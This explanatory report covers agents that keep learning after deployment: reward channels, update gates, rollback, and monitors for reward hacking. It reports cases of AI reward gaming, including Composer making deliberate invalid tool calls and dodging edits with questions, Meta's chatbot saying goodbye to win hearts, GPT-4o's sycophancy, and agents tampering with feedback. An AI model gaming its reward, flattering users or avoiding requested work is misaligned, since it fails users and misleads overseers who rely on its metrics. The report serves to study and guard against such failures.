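# Monitoring Rewards and Gating Updates in Agents That Keep Learning After Deployment

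## What does it mean for a deployed agent to keep learning?

An agent that keeps learning after deployment is an AI system whose behaviour changes because of what happens while people use it. With most AI systems, a developer trains, tests and releases a model whose weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) then stay fixed until the next release. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) notes that such a model usually gains nothing from the vast range of real tasks it meets. *Learning on the Job* (2026) lists difficulties that help explain why developers keep the weights fixed: changing them while a system is in use requires training infrastructure, risks wiping out old skills, and calls for new evaluation and safety tests with every update.

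Learning after deployment is attractive because real users are hard to imitate. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues (2026) describe one of the few products that already learn this way, a coding assistant made by the software company Cursor. They point out that a developer can simulate a computer much more easily than the person using it. But learning from real use is also risky, because the learning signal comes from live events that nobody fully controls. If the signal stops measuring what the designers wanted, each update can make the agent worse while its score goes up.

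### The loop, one step at a time

Take a coding assistant that proposes edits inside a programmer's editor and earns a reward when the user keeps an edit.

First, the assistant takes in a situation (the open file, the last few keystrokes, perhaps a request) and chooses an action, which is either to make an edit or to do nothing. Its policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of action a in situation s. In a language model, the weights determine these probabilities. The policy must remain somewhat random, because the assistant learns by comparing what followed different actions.

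After the agent suggests an edit, the user may keep it, undo it, type over it or leave, and software has to turn that reaction into a record. In RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, a guide to building such a loop, the editor plugin reports an acceptance when the user presses the Tab key. It reports a rejection when the user edits something else or ten seconds pass without Tab, even if the user is still reading the suggestion.

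The record next becomes a number. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, works through a simple case. Suppose the operator wants a suggestion to appear only if the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance of acceptance, showing the suggestion has an expected reward of

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

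The expected reward is +0.15 at p = 0.4 and −0.15 at p = 0.1, so a policy that maximises reward shows the first suggestion and withholds the second without anyone having to program the 25% rule separately.

A transition records one step of an agent's experience: the situation, the action, the reward and the next situation. Many systems keep recent transitions in a replay buffer, from which the training program draws batches, so that it can use each transition more than once. In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) built a learning service around such a buffer and varied how many updates a transition could stay in it. With one of their training methods, performance improved as they raised the limit from 1 update to 25, but learning became unstable beyond that. The buffer matters for protecting the agent because a misleading transition can affect many updates before it leaves.

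The training program then changes the weights. In the policy-gradient method that Jain describes, the direction of the change is the average, over the recorded actions, of ∇ log π(a | s) multiplied by the reward. This makes a rewarded action more probable in that situation and a penalised one less probable, and a larger reward or penalty has a larger effect. Some rewards arrive long after the action that earned them, as when an early edit turns out to be useful twenty edits later. Many methods handle this with a value function, a learned prediction of the total future reward that follows from a situation and an action. A reward model is also learned, but it predicts only the immediate reward.

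Finally, the operator serves the new checkpoint, or saved version of the weights. Jain says it takes 1.5 to 2 hours to roll out a checkpoint of Cursor's completion model and collect the data for the next step. For the larger assistant, Jackson and colleagues put the whole cycle at about five hours. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) describes an experiment in which small models meant for phones and laptops are trained once a night.

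Errors compound because the new checkpoint produces the next round of data. For example, an assistant that has drifted towards trivial edits collects reactions mostly to trivial edits. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) raises the same worry about attackers, because where serving and observing overlap, hostile inputs during use feed directly into the next round of learning.

### What makes an update harmful

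The reward channel is everything between an event in the world and the observed reward, which is the number the learner receives. For the coding assistant, the channel includes the plugin, the ten-second timer, the logs, the formula and the user's reactions. The intended reward, which the agent never receives directly, is what the designers want it to maximise, here perhaps working code that the user is still happy with a month later. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) separate the two rewards in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* because standard theory assumes that they coincide.

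Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, turn this distinction into a test for a single update. Write J_obs(π) for the total observed reward that policy π can expect, with later rewards counting for less, and J_int(π) for the same sum in intended reward. An update from π to π′ is harmful if

J_obs(π′) > J_obs(π) and J_int(π′) < J_int(π).

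Suppose that on 100 occasions the present assistant shows 50 edits and users keep 20, for an observed reward of 20 × 0.75 − 30 × 0.25 = 7.5. Of the 20 kept edits, 16 are sound and 4 hide a bug. If the intended reward is 1 for a sound edit and −2 for one that hides a bug, the total is 16 − 8 = 8. After an update, the assistant writes more plausible-looking code. Users now keep 30 of the 50 edits, and the observed reward rises to 17.5. But only 18 of those edits are sound and 12 hide a bug, so the intended reward falls to 18 − 24 = −6. The operator's dashboard would reveal an update that lowered both rewards, but it makes this one look like a success, and the operator can't calculate the intended reward because nobody has found the hidden bugs yet.

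Reward hacking means raising the observed reward while doing worse on the intended one. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) gave the first formal definition, as a property of a pair of reward functions. It calls a proxy reward unhackable if raising its expected total can never lower the expected total of the true reward. It proves that, across all stochastic policies, two reward functions can meet this condition only if one of them is constant, and an agent can't learn anything from a constant reward. The theorem covers all possible policies, but a real training run visits few of them, and the theorem doesn't establish how often such a run will raise the proxy reward while lowering the true one.

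*Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead compares a policy with a fixed base policy, such as ordinary human driving in a traffic simulation. A policy hacks the reward when its true reward is below the base policy's. The two tests can give different results. An update that takes the coding assistant from excellent to merely good while its score rises fails Opryshko and colleagues' test, but it isn't a hack under the *Correlated Proxies* definition as long as the assistant stays above the base. But a fixed base makes a slow decline easier to notice when each step down is too small to measure, so an operator probably wants both comparisons.

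Reward tampering is reward hacking in which the agent interferes with the reward channel. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) contrasts it with gaming, where the agent exploits a badly specified reward without interfering with the channel. An assistant is gaming the reward if it offers edits too small for anyone to bother undoing, and tampering with it if it edits the plugin so that undo events never reach the log. The distinction is less clear when people are part of the channel. Everitt and colleagues mention the hypothesis that social media algorithms influence their users' emotions to get more "likes", and they would count this as tampering if the intended task was to serve useful content.

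The reward can also go wrong without any exploit, because a user's reaction can't reflect information the user didn't have. In one of Kongsilp's experiments, simulated customers could see their conversation with a service agent but not the database where the agent was supposed to do the work. A separate model read the customers' reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it passed on for learning were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent.

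### Three levels of adaptation

Changing the weights is only one way for an agent to learn from use. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of adaptation above a frozen system, which carries nothing over from one query to the next.

- Within a session, the system accumulates information in its context window, the text that the model reads before each answer. A user who writes "this project uses tabs" gets tabs until the session ends.
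- In stored memory, the system writes to an external store and reads from it later. The assistant saves a note about tabs and finds it again next week. The weights have not moved.
- In the weights, experience changes the parameters themselves. The preference for tabs becomes part of the policy, with no note that anyone could open and delete.

A system can combine all three. Stored memory and weight changes can apply to one user or to everyone, and when weights are shared, one programmer's reactions change the assistant that others get. Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude ordinary version releases and one-off retraining that a user starts from their definition. An assistant on a five-hour training cycle is a borderline case, but it counts as learning after deployment because it keeps adapting without a new decision to train each time.

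Whether the third level is worthwhile depends on the task. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) compared adaptation through context and weights, using a nine-billion-parameter model on 109 tasks in four environments. Keeping past attempts in context raised the success rate from 28.8% to 49.4%, and adding weight updates raised it only to 51.6%. Fallah and colleagues found a much larger benefit from weight updates on a task where an adapting attacker tried to make the model break its rules. The model resisted 27.2% of the time without training, 24.1% with in-context learning, and 75.2% with the best weight-updating method.

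Weights persist without taking up room in the context, but they are the hardest level to supervise. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* that deeper changes can influence more decisions and become harder to trace or reverse. According to the talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, many techniques for evaluating and aligning models also assume a single static base model. The gates below matter most for this third level, which is the main subject from here on.

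### Where a gate can stand

A modification gate is a rule, test or person that decides whether a proposed change to a learning agent takes effect. If the gate rejects the proposed version, called the candidate, the agent keeps its current version, called the incumbent. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes this decision as a trade-off between false acceptance, which lets a bad change through, and false rejection, which blocks a good one.

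Small error rates add up when the agent changes often. One checkpoint every five hours means about 1,750 decisions a year, and a 1% chance of false acceptance at each would let through 17 or 18 bad versions on average. An error budget therefore limits the total probability of false acceptance over the system's life.

Rolling back an agent returns it to an earlier checkpoint. This restores its configuration but, as Lonkar (2026) stresses in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, cannot reverse actions it has already taken in the outside world. If users accepted buggy code from the agent last week, that code is still in their projects. The transitions that the bad version collected also stay in the replay buffer unless the operator removes them.

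The earliest place for a gate is just before the agent learns from an event, where it checks a single transition. The judge in Kongsilp's experiments, which decides which of the day's attempts become lessons, is a simple example. Opryshko and colleagues built a more elaborate gate. It forecasts two policies, one trained with the new transition and one without, and admits the transition only if including it does not lower the agent's current estimate of its return.

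Such a gate has to keep up with user requests. Jain reports more than 400 million requests a day for Cursor's completion model, or about 4,600 a second, so a check that takes a lot of compute can cover only some of them. Opryshko and colleagues run theirs only when the observed reward differs from the reward model's prediction by a set margin. A gate that checks records one at a time also misses whatever a single record does not contain. An edit that the user kept looks the same whether or not it has a bug that will surface in a month, and thousands of individually harmless transitions can still add up to a harmful update.

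A second gate can run after the training program computes an update but before the weights change. It inspects the batch of data and the proposed change. *MMLA* (2026), a design for a learning architecture, requires at this point that the files are intact and belong together, that the model's output probabilities move by less than a fixed cap, and that tests on a set of inputs find no severe harm. If any check fails, the old weights stay in place.

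The gate runs once per update. That means nightly in Kongsilp's set-up and throughout the day in a service like that of Fallah and colleagues, though their published algorithm has no accept-or-reject step. The gate's weakness is that a small change can still be a bad one. A hundred changes that each stay under the cap can also add up to a large change, which the operator may miss without also measuring the distance from an older, fixed checkpoint.

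A gate can examine a whole candidate checkpoint before users get it. Jackson and colleagues run each candidate through their test suites about every five hours, looking for significant regressions. Lonkar asks for a stricter gate, in which the developer freezes the candidate and then tests it on fresh data that played no part in making it. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) adds records of where the update came from, which base model it belongs to, what tasks it is for and how to undo it.

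A gate at this point tests behaviour, which mostly has to be inferred at the two earlier gates. It still misses anything the tests leave out, including how real users will respond. The average score can also rise even when the candidate fails some cases that the incumbent handled, so Luo and colleagues want a task-by-task regression check alongside the overall score. By this stage it is also harder to tell which of many thousands of transitions caused a fault.

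The gate in the last position checks proposed changes to the objective and the learning code, including the reward formula, the rules for logging and discarding data, the training program and the other gates. It also inspects everything that depends on the proposed change. It runs perhaps a few times a month, but each decision affects every later update. In the example from Jain, changing the penalty for a rejected suggestion from −0.25 to −0.5 raises the minimum chance of acceptance at which the assistant should make a suggestion from 25% to 40%. Lengthening the plugin's ten-second timer would raise the measured acceptance rate even if the assistant stayed the same.

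An operator cannot tell from reading the code for a new reward how a policy will behave after weeks of training on it. The operator also cannot compare scores from before and after the change as if they were on the same scale. Luo and colleagues recommend tests that the revision cannot rewrite, and they warn that old and new rewards may share sensing errors.

It also matters which standard is used to judge a change. A reward of 1 for every edit, whether or not the edit was kept, would give the maximum score to an assistant that never stopped editing. Current-utility optimisation avoids this problem by judging a proposed change by the agent's current goals rather than the goals it would have afterwards. But if the current goals are wrong, the same rule can block their correction.

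## What has happened when products learned from their users' reactions?

Only a few companies have described what happened when they trained a product on its users' behaviour, and most of the facts come from the companies alone. Cursor's systems learn more or less continuously. OpenAI, Meta and GitHub updated more slowly, by building separate versions of a model, but their rewards and metrics went wrong in much the same ways as Cursor's.

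### Coding assistants and the free way out

Cursor first used live learning for Tab, the completion model behind the 25% example above. The real reward also accounts for a suggestion's size and the possibility of jumping elsewhere in the code to suggest more. In September 2025 Jain reported that the new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted roughly as many suggestions as before and had fewer bad ones to ignore. This is an improvement, but a reward based on acceptance was likely to raise acceptance, and the figures don't measure whether the accepted code was any better.

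Composer, Cursor's larger assistant, edits files and runs commands for users. Each training cycle uses billions of tokens (word fragments) from its interactions with users. In March 2026 Jackson and colleagues reported an A/B test, in which different users get different versions at the same time. Live training made Composer's edits 2.28% more likely to stay in the user's code and dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less likely, and it cut latency, the delay before a response, by 10.3%. Cursor hasn't published the number of users, the margins of error or the underlying rates. At Cursor's scale the differences are probably more than noise, but they are small. Composer also gets its feedback within about an hour of suggesting an edit, so that feedback can't reflect a bug that surfaces a month later.

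Jackson and colleagues describe two reward hacks. The first involved tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read files or run programs. Cursor's training code originally discarded any example that contained an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because it then received no negative reward for failing.

A model can learn from an example even when that example is discarded from training. Suppose that Composer succeeds at some hard task 20% of the time and earns 1 for success and −1 for failure. A real attempt then has an expected reward of −0.6, so training makes real attempts less probable. Because the probabilities of all possible actions must add up to one, other actions become more probable, including the broken call, whose probability is never directly reduced because it is discarded. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls and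 treating them as negative examples. In this hypothetical case, a reward of −0.5 for a broken call would still be better than the −0.6 expected from an attempt, but a reward of −1 would be worse.

The second hack was subtler. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written, so it learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit looked risky. Some of those questions were presumably useful, but nothing in the reward discouraged Composer from asking too many. Jackson and colleagues write that without intervention the editing rate falls precipitously. Cursor's staff noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward function, but they haven't published the new formula.

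Tab can also avoid a penalty by showing nothing, and this option is a good idea because Tab users haven't asked for anything. Composer users have made a request, so an option without a penalty lets Composer avoid doing what they asked.

Jackson and colleagues credit monitoring with catching the second hack and don't mention the test suites that every checkpoint must pass. If each checkpoint made 1% fewer edits than the one before, no single comparison between checkpoints would look alarming, but at one checkpoint every five hours the editing rate would fall by about 29% in a week. If Cursor calculates persistence, its headline metric, as a share of the edits that Composer makes, dropping the risky edits would even improve it.

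According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company tuned the original version of Copilot, its coding assistant, for the highest possible acceptance rate, and later realised that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. It then also began to optimise for other measures, including the number of characters that users accept and keep. An early version trained with reinforcement learning favoured longer completions too strongly and padded its code with comments, so GitHub limited comments and penalised unnecessary ones. GitHub now reports 20% more accepted and retained characters and a 12% higher acceptance rate, and says that it ships a model only after statistically significant improvements with real users.

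### Do real users make hacks harder to sustain?

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training carries a greater risk of reward hacking, because a model can exploit any part of the system that turns behaviour into reward. But they argue that hacks are also harder to get away with, because real users want to get something done and object when they can't, while a simulation just gives the cheating model a higher score. They therefore see each attempted hack as a report of a bug in the training system.

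Federico Cassano, the research lead on Cursor's Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that models can sometimes recognise a fake environment and try tricks there that they don't use in production. Cursor has also continued to have trouble with simulated training. The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) reports that Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as its predecessor and warned of more reward hacking as a result.

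Cursor's two examples fit the argument less well. Users may well have disliked the broken tool calls, but the training code discarded those examples, so the model never learned from that dislike. In the case of the clarifying questions, Cursor's engineers had to notice the falling editing rate and change the reward. A bug report is useful only if somebody reads it, and until then the model keeps learning in its five-hour loop.

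The reports may also keep coming. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) studied models that search for loopholes in regulations, and found that with realistic rules, reinforcement learning kept adapting after each loophole was closed. It recovered 61% of the loopholes in historical regulations, compared with 54% for the next best method. It had no such lead on made-up rules, where the loopholes were planted and the search ran out of new ones sooner. A coding product differs from a body of law, but it also has many interacting parts, and Cursor keeps changing them.

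The larger difficulty is the stated assumption by Jackson and colleagues that increasing the reward improves the model if the reward captures what users want. Users sometimes reward a model for hacking the reward, so this condition does not always hold.

### Meta's experiment with hearts

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when a model learns to earn "Love Reactions", the hearts that users of Meta's chatbot can attach to its replies. Users give a heart to about 0.1% of replies. The Meta team chose this signal partly because people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot a week or two later. Ten percentage points more hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of staying. This is a correlation, and people can return to a chatbot for reasons other than its usefulness.

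The team trained a reward model on a million logged replies to predict the chance that a reply would get a heart. It then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter language model that differed only in the weight given to this prediction, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. All three gave a weight of 0.7 to a helpfulness score and 0.3 to a safety score. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

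| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million replies | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 1,000 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | about 1,097 | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | about 1,280 | −16% | 2.8% |

The gain at the lower weight is only just distinguishable from chance, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7 to 187 extra hearts per million replies. The gain at the higher weight is clear, but it came with a 16% drop in the helpfulness score. That drop is hard to reconcile with the paper's summary that training maintained helpfulness and safety.

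The trained models became more cheerful and also said goodbye more often. People often give a heart as they finish a conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to get one. In one exchange, the version with the highest weight, 0.3, repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. The hack seems to have grown with the weight and become obvious at 0.3, the only version in which Han and colleagues found visible hacking. The middle version already showed about 60% of the total increase in "bye", and one of its sample replies in the paper answers a greeting with a farewell. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

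Meta's researchers detected it by reading replies and counting words. To remedy it, they tried several weights and preferred the lower one. They also suggest a stricter design that counts hearts only when the helpfulness score is high.

Across ten earlier models, the average predicted heart rate on 10,000 fixed prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. Han and colleagues conclude that Meta could use this prediction as a release gate and block any model with a lower one, provided that it also checks helpfulness, factuality and safety. Those checks are essential because the reward model predicted users' reactions well, but the reactions were a poor guide to what Meta wanted. Without them, the gate would have let through the version that kept saying goodbye, because that version earned the most hearts.

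### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, is the best-documented failure of this kind, because journalists have compared the company's account with what its employees remember. OpenAI published two accounts. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the failure to excessive focus on short-term feedback. The programmer Simon Willison called this account "relatively thin" and likened the second to a good postmortem of a service outage (Willison, 2025).

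That second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), traces the problem to a combination of changes in the update: a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changes to memory, and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been restraining sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them at the expense of honesty.

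As a hypothetical example, suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. With 20% of the weight on user ratings, the honest reply scores higher overall, 0.74 to 0.66. With 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. If two changes each moved 20% of the weight to user ratings, each would look harmless when tested alone, but together they would make the flattering reply score higher.

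In *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, a Wall Street Journal story reprinted by Low (2025), Sam Schechner and colleagues report that OpenAI had already trained GPT-4o on users' choices in head-to-head comparisons, which ChatGPT showed millions of times a day. Some staff had warned that overusing such signals could make the model unsafe.

Before release, the April candidate went through automated tests of ability and behaviour, safety evaluations, hands-on testing by experts and an A/B test with a small number of users. The automated tests generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and a flattering model passes those easily. The A/B test was also positive. Users preferred this version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to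 it daily, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025). Their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, is based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

OpenAI writes that some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and set up a channel on the messaging service Slack to discuss sycophancy. The accounts may be compatible if that discussion took place outside the formal test. Either way, OpenAI knew of doubts, weighed them against the favourable numbers and launched, which it has since called the wrong decision.

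The A/B test was a weak check for this fault. OpenAI's A/B tests look at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and the update had added the thumbs ratings to the training reward. A model that had become better at winning approval would therefore do well in the test because of the fault. RLinf's guide to building a loop like Cursor's has this weakness to a greater degree, since it trains on acceptance and then deploys the new model if an A/B test shows higher acceptance. The expert testers were useful because their judgement didn't come from the signals used as reward.

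OpenAI fixed the problem fairly quickly. It began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users complained publicly over the weekend, as Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune, and by Sunday the company had concluded that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before each conversation. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

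But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the version OpenAI rolled back to, a late March model known as GG, was also sycophantic. Going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. Rollback works only if there is an earlier checkpoint that is both good enough to use and free of the fault, and when a fault builds up over several updates, there may not be one.

### After the repair

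OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behaviour and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B results look good. VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind-test GPT-5 vs. GPT-4o* reports that the company cut sycophantic responses from 14.5% to under 6% in GPT-5, released in August 2025.

Many users found GPT-5 cold, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. In October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. By December, the Journal reports, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was asking employees for "better use of user signals". OpenAI had by then adjusted its training to limit the influence of user feedback, and a spokeswoman said the company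 balances that feedback with expert review and extensive testing. Still, a fix that makes a model less pleasing will tend to lower the metrics a company uses to judge its product, so the pressure to undo it remains.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. These cases extend well beyond the few days of the April update. OpenAI and others say it remains unclear to what extent AI causes such crises.

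Faults can also last longer than the reward that produced them. OpenAI found that its models had started mentioning goblins and gremlins in unrelated answers, and traced this to a reward for the style of ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, not to users' ratings. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that this personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, which works out to about 78 times as many mentions per response as elsewhere. The habit still spread beyond that personality. Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* quotes OpenAI's explanation that later training can reinforce a rewarded habit in other contexts, especially when developers reuse a model's outputs as training data.

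OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that the company retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. But OpenAI had already begun training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, and employees who tested that model noticed goblins immediately. This fault was mostly funny, but a less conspicuous one could pass into the next model in the same way.

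### What the companies have not published

Employees and users' complaints at the time partly confirm the GPT-4o story. Cursor is the only source for its results, its two hacks and their repairs, and GitHub is the only source for its own account. Meta's paper gives the most statistical detail, but it describes an experiment with three fixed versions, so it can't show how a hack develops when each version collects the data for the next.

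None of these companies has published how many candidate updates went through its gate, how many were blocked, or how many good updates were blocked by mistake. Cursor doesn't define the "significant regressions" that would stop a checkpoint, and outsiders can't tell whether its gate has ever rejected one. Cursor also hasn't disclosed how long either hack lasted or how many users encountered it, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed the weights in its reward. No company has compared its live reward over time with an independent measure of what it wanted, such as bugs found months later in code that users had kept.

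The published cases are also a biased sample, because a company can describe only the hacks it has found. Farewells, goblins, superfluous comments and missing edits are easy to count once somebody thinks to count them. Code that looks right but fails later is much harder to count, and if any of these products has learned to write more of it, the evidence so far would probably look the same.

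## How can operators tell that a reward has stopped measuring what they want?

If the average reward climbs from 0.60 to 0.70, the agent may have improved or it may have found a hack, and an operator can't tell which from the reward alone. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved a version of this for agents in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, and worked out what extra information an agent would need. An operator who sees only the same numbers as the agent has the same problem.

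### Why one source of reward is not enough

In their model, every situation s has an intended reward R_int(s) between 0 and 1. A corruption function C, which can differ between situations, turns this into the observed reward, R_obs(s) = C_s(R_int(s)). For example, a house robot might find that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and always produces an observed reward of 1.

Any such world has a mirror image in which the intended reward is 1 − R_int(s) and the corruption function subtracts its input from 1 before applying C. The two subtractions cancel, so the agent observes the same rewards in both worlds and acts the same way. But its intended rewards in the two worlds add to 1 at every step, so any gain in one world is matched by an equal loss in the other.

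If nothing rules out either world, no policy does well in both. The robot could leave the shower and bake cakes, but the reward for cakes may be the corrupt one. Regret is how far a policy falls short of the best policy for someone who knows the intended reward. Every policy's worst-case regret is, by the theorem, at least half that of the worst possible policy.

This theorem doesn't allow for the fact that operators usually know something about where a channel can fail, but that partial knowledge may not be enough either. Everitt and colleagues also describe environments where the agent can reach every situation, good rewards are plentiful and at most two situations are corrupt. An agent that maximises observed reward can settle permanently in a corrupt situation, and so can a more careful agent that treats observed reward only as evidence about the intended one. With 100 risky situations,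 the average loss approaches 0.99 per step out of a maximum of 1. These are worst cases, and the proof doesn't show how common they are. They happen because the agent learns a situation's reward only by being there, so it never gets evidence that a corrupt situation's high observed reward is wrong.

When the reward observed in a situation may be corrupt, the agent can learn about that situation from other sources. Suppose at most q sources of information are corrupt. The agent can then learn a situation's intended reward if at least one source that reports on it is known to be safe, or if more than 2q sources report on it, because a majority of them must be right. Three sources are enough if one may be corrupt, and five if two may be.

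The vote fails if the sources share a fault. Three of Kongsilp's simulated customers would have agreed and been wrong, because none of them could see the database. OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o measured thumbs ratings, which were also part of the training reward. A useful second source for a coding assistant would have to contain information missing from the user's reaction, such as the results of hidden tests or a bug report a month later.

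### Asking about actions the agent did not take

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) separate the feedback on an action from the effects of taking it. Their agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, asks a supervisor to rate the other, and learns only from that rating.

Suppose an honest edit deserves a rating of 1 and tampering deserves 0, but tampering adds 5 to the next rating. The agent chooses each half the time. If it learns from ratings of the action it took, the honest edit earns 1 and tampering earns 5, so training reinforces tampering. With decoupled approval, the extra 5 is added half the time, whichever action the supervisor is rating. The honest edit averages 3.5 and tampering averages 2.5, which preserves the true difference of 1.

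The update is proportional to (δ(s, k) + c) ∇ log π(k | s), where k is the action under review, δ is the rating without tampering, and c is the amount tampering adds to it. Since c doesn't depend on k, and ∇ log π(k | s) averages to zero over actions sampled from the policy, c doesn't change the average update.

Uesato and colleagues tested whether agents tamper with their feedback in a 3D game where the agent collects apples and can push around the blocks that store its feedback. A standard reinforcement learning agent tampered in 78% of episodes. A policy-gradient agent that learned from ratings of its own actions tampered in 18%, and the decoupled version of that agent tampered in 6%. An agent whose feedback was out of reach also disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes, so the decoupled agent's tampering was probably accidental.

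The guarantee holds only if tampering raises all ratings equally. A coding product could send reviewers a second suggestion that no user ever sees. This would protect against an assistant that puts people in a generous mood, but not against one that teaches them to prefer large edits, because that influence favours some suggestions over others. The supervisor must also be able to judge an action's long-term consequences. A reviewer who misses a hidden bug will approve the suggestion containing it whether or not the feedback is decoupled. In these experiments, the supervisor was a program with access to the true rewards. More recent work on language models, described later in this section, has concentrated on detecting hacks.

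### Watching the reward stream

The monitors that take the least extra work use numbers the operator already has. One is the gap between the observed reward and what a reward model predicts for the same situation and action. A single gap means little, because a user either keeps a suggestion or doesn't. But suppose the reward model predicts that users will keep 30% of a certain kind of suggestion, and they keep 45% of 400 such suggestions. The difference is more than six standard errors, so something has changed that the reward model didn't learn from past data.

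This monitor avoids false alarms on some real improvements. If the assistant starts making suggestions that the reward model already rates highly, the prediction rises along with the reward. But the monitor also misses any hack that the reward model has learned to predict. Meta's reward model predicted hearts well, so the gap would probably have stayed small as the chatbot said goodbye more and more often. Retraining the reward model on recent data also closes the gap, which is a reason to keep a frozen copy, although a frozen copy raises more false alarms as users and projects change. The delay is usually only the time it takes to collect one batch, so the gap can also trigger more resource-intensive checks, as in Opryshko and colleagues' gate.

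Another approach is to look for a change in the reward itself. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is a standard method for finding small but lasting changes. Each reading, say the average reward over a five-hour training cycle, becomes a number z, its distance from a fixed baseline in standard deviations. A running total S starts at 0, and each reading updates it:

S = max(0, S + z − 0.5).

The monitor keeps a running total, S, of how many standard deviations each reward reading is above the normal average. It subtracts 0.5 from each reading before adding it, which pulls S back towards zero while nothing has changed, and it never lets S fall below zero. Starting from zero, readings of 0.3, 1.4, 0.8 and −0.1 take S to 0, 0.9, 1.2 and 0.6. An alarm goes off when S reaches 5. If the reward rises by one standard deviation and stays there, S gains 0.5 per reading on average and reaches 5 after about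 ten readings. A simpler rule that waits for any single reading above three standard deviations would take about 44 readings to catch the same rise, with slightly more false alarms.

If the readings are independent and roughly normal, CUSUM gives a false alarm about once every 940 readings, or every 195 days at one reading every five hours. It catches the rise in about two days. Smaller rises take much longer to catch, about 38 readings for half a standard deviation and about 140, or a month, for a quarter. Weekends, holidays and product launches make neighbouring readings similar, so the real false alarm rate will be higher unless the operator corrects for them.

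The bigger problem is that a genuine improvement of one standard deviation sets off the same alarm after the same ten readings. Training is meant to raise the reward, so upward alarms should be routine in a healthy system, and the operator can use them only as a cue to check other evidence. The alarm also misses a slow hack if the operator keeps recalculating the baseline. A second total that tracks falls in the reward is easier to interpret, because a sudden drop often means that a sensor or logging script has broken.

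*Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) combines ten statistics of this kind, including the reward's trend, its variance and the number of jumps above three standard deviations. An algorithm then looks for unusual combinations. It is set to assume that 10% of cases are anomalous, so it would still flag about a tenth of the cases in a similar stream with no hacking. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, considers simple anomaly detection insufficient for language models because their hacks increasingly lie in the meaning of their text and in their internal states.

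### Counting what the agent does

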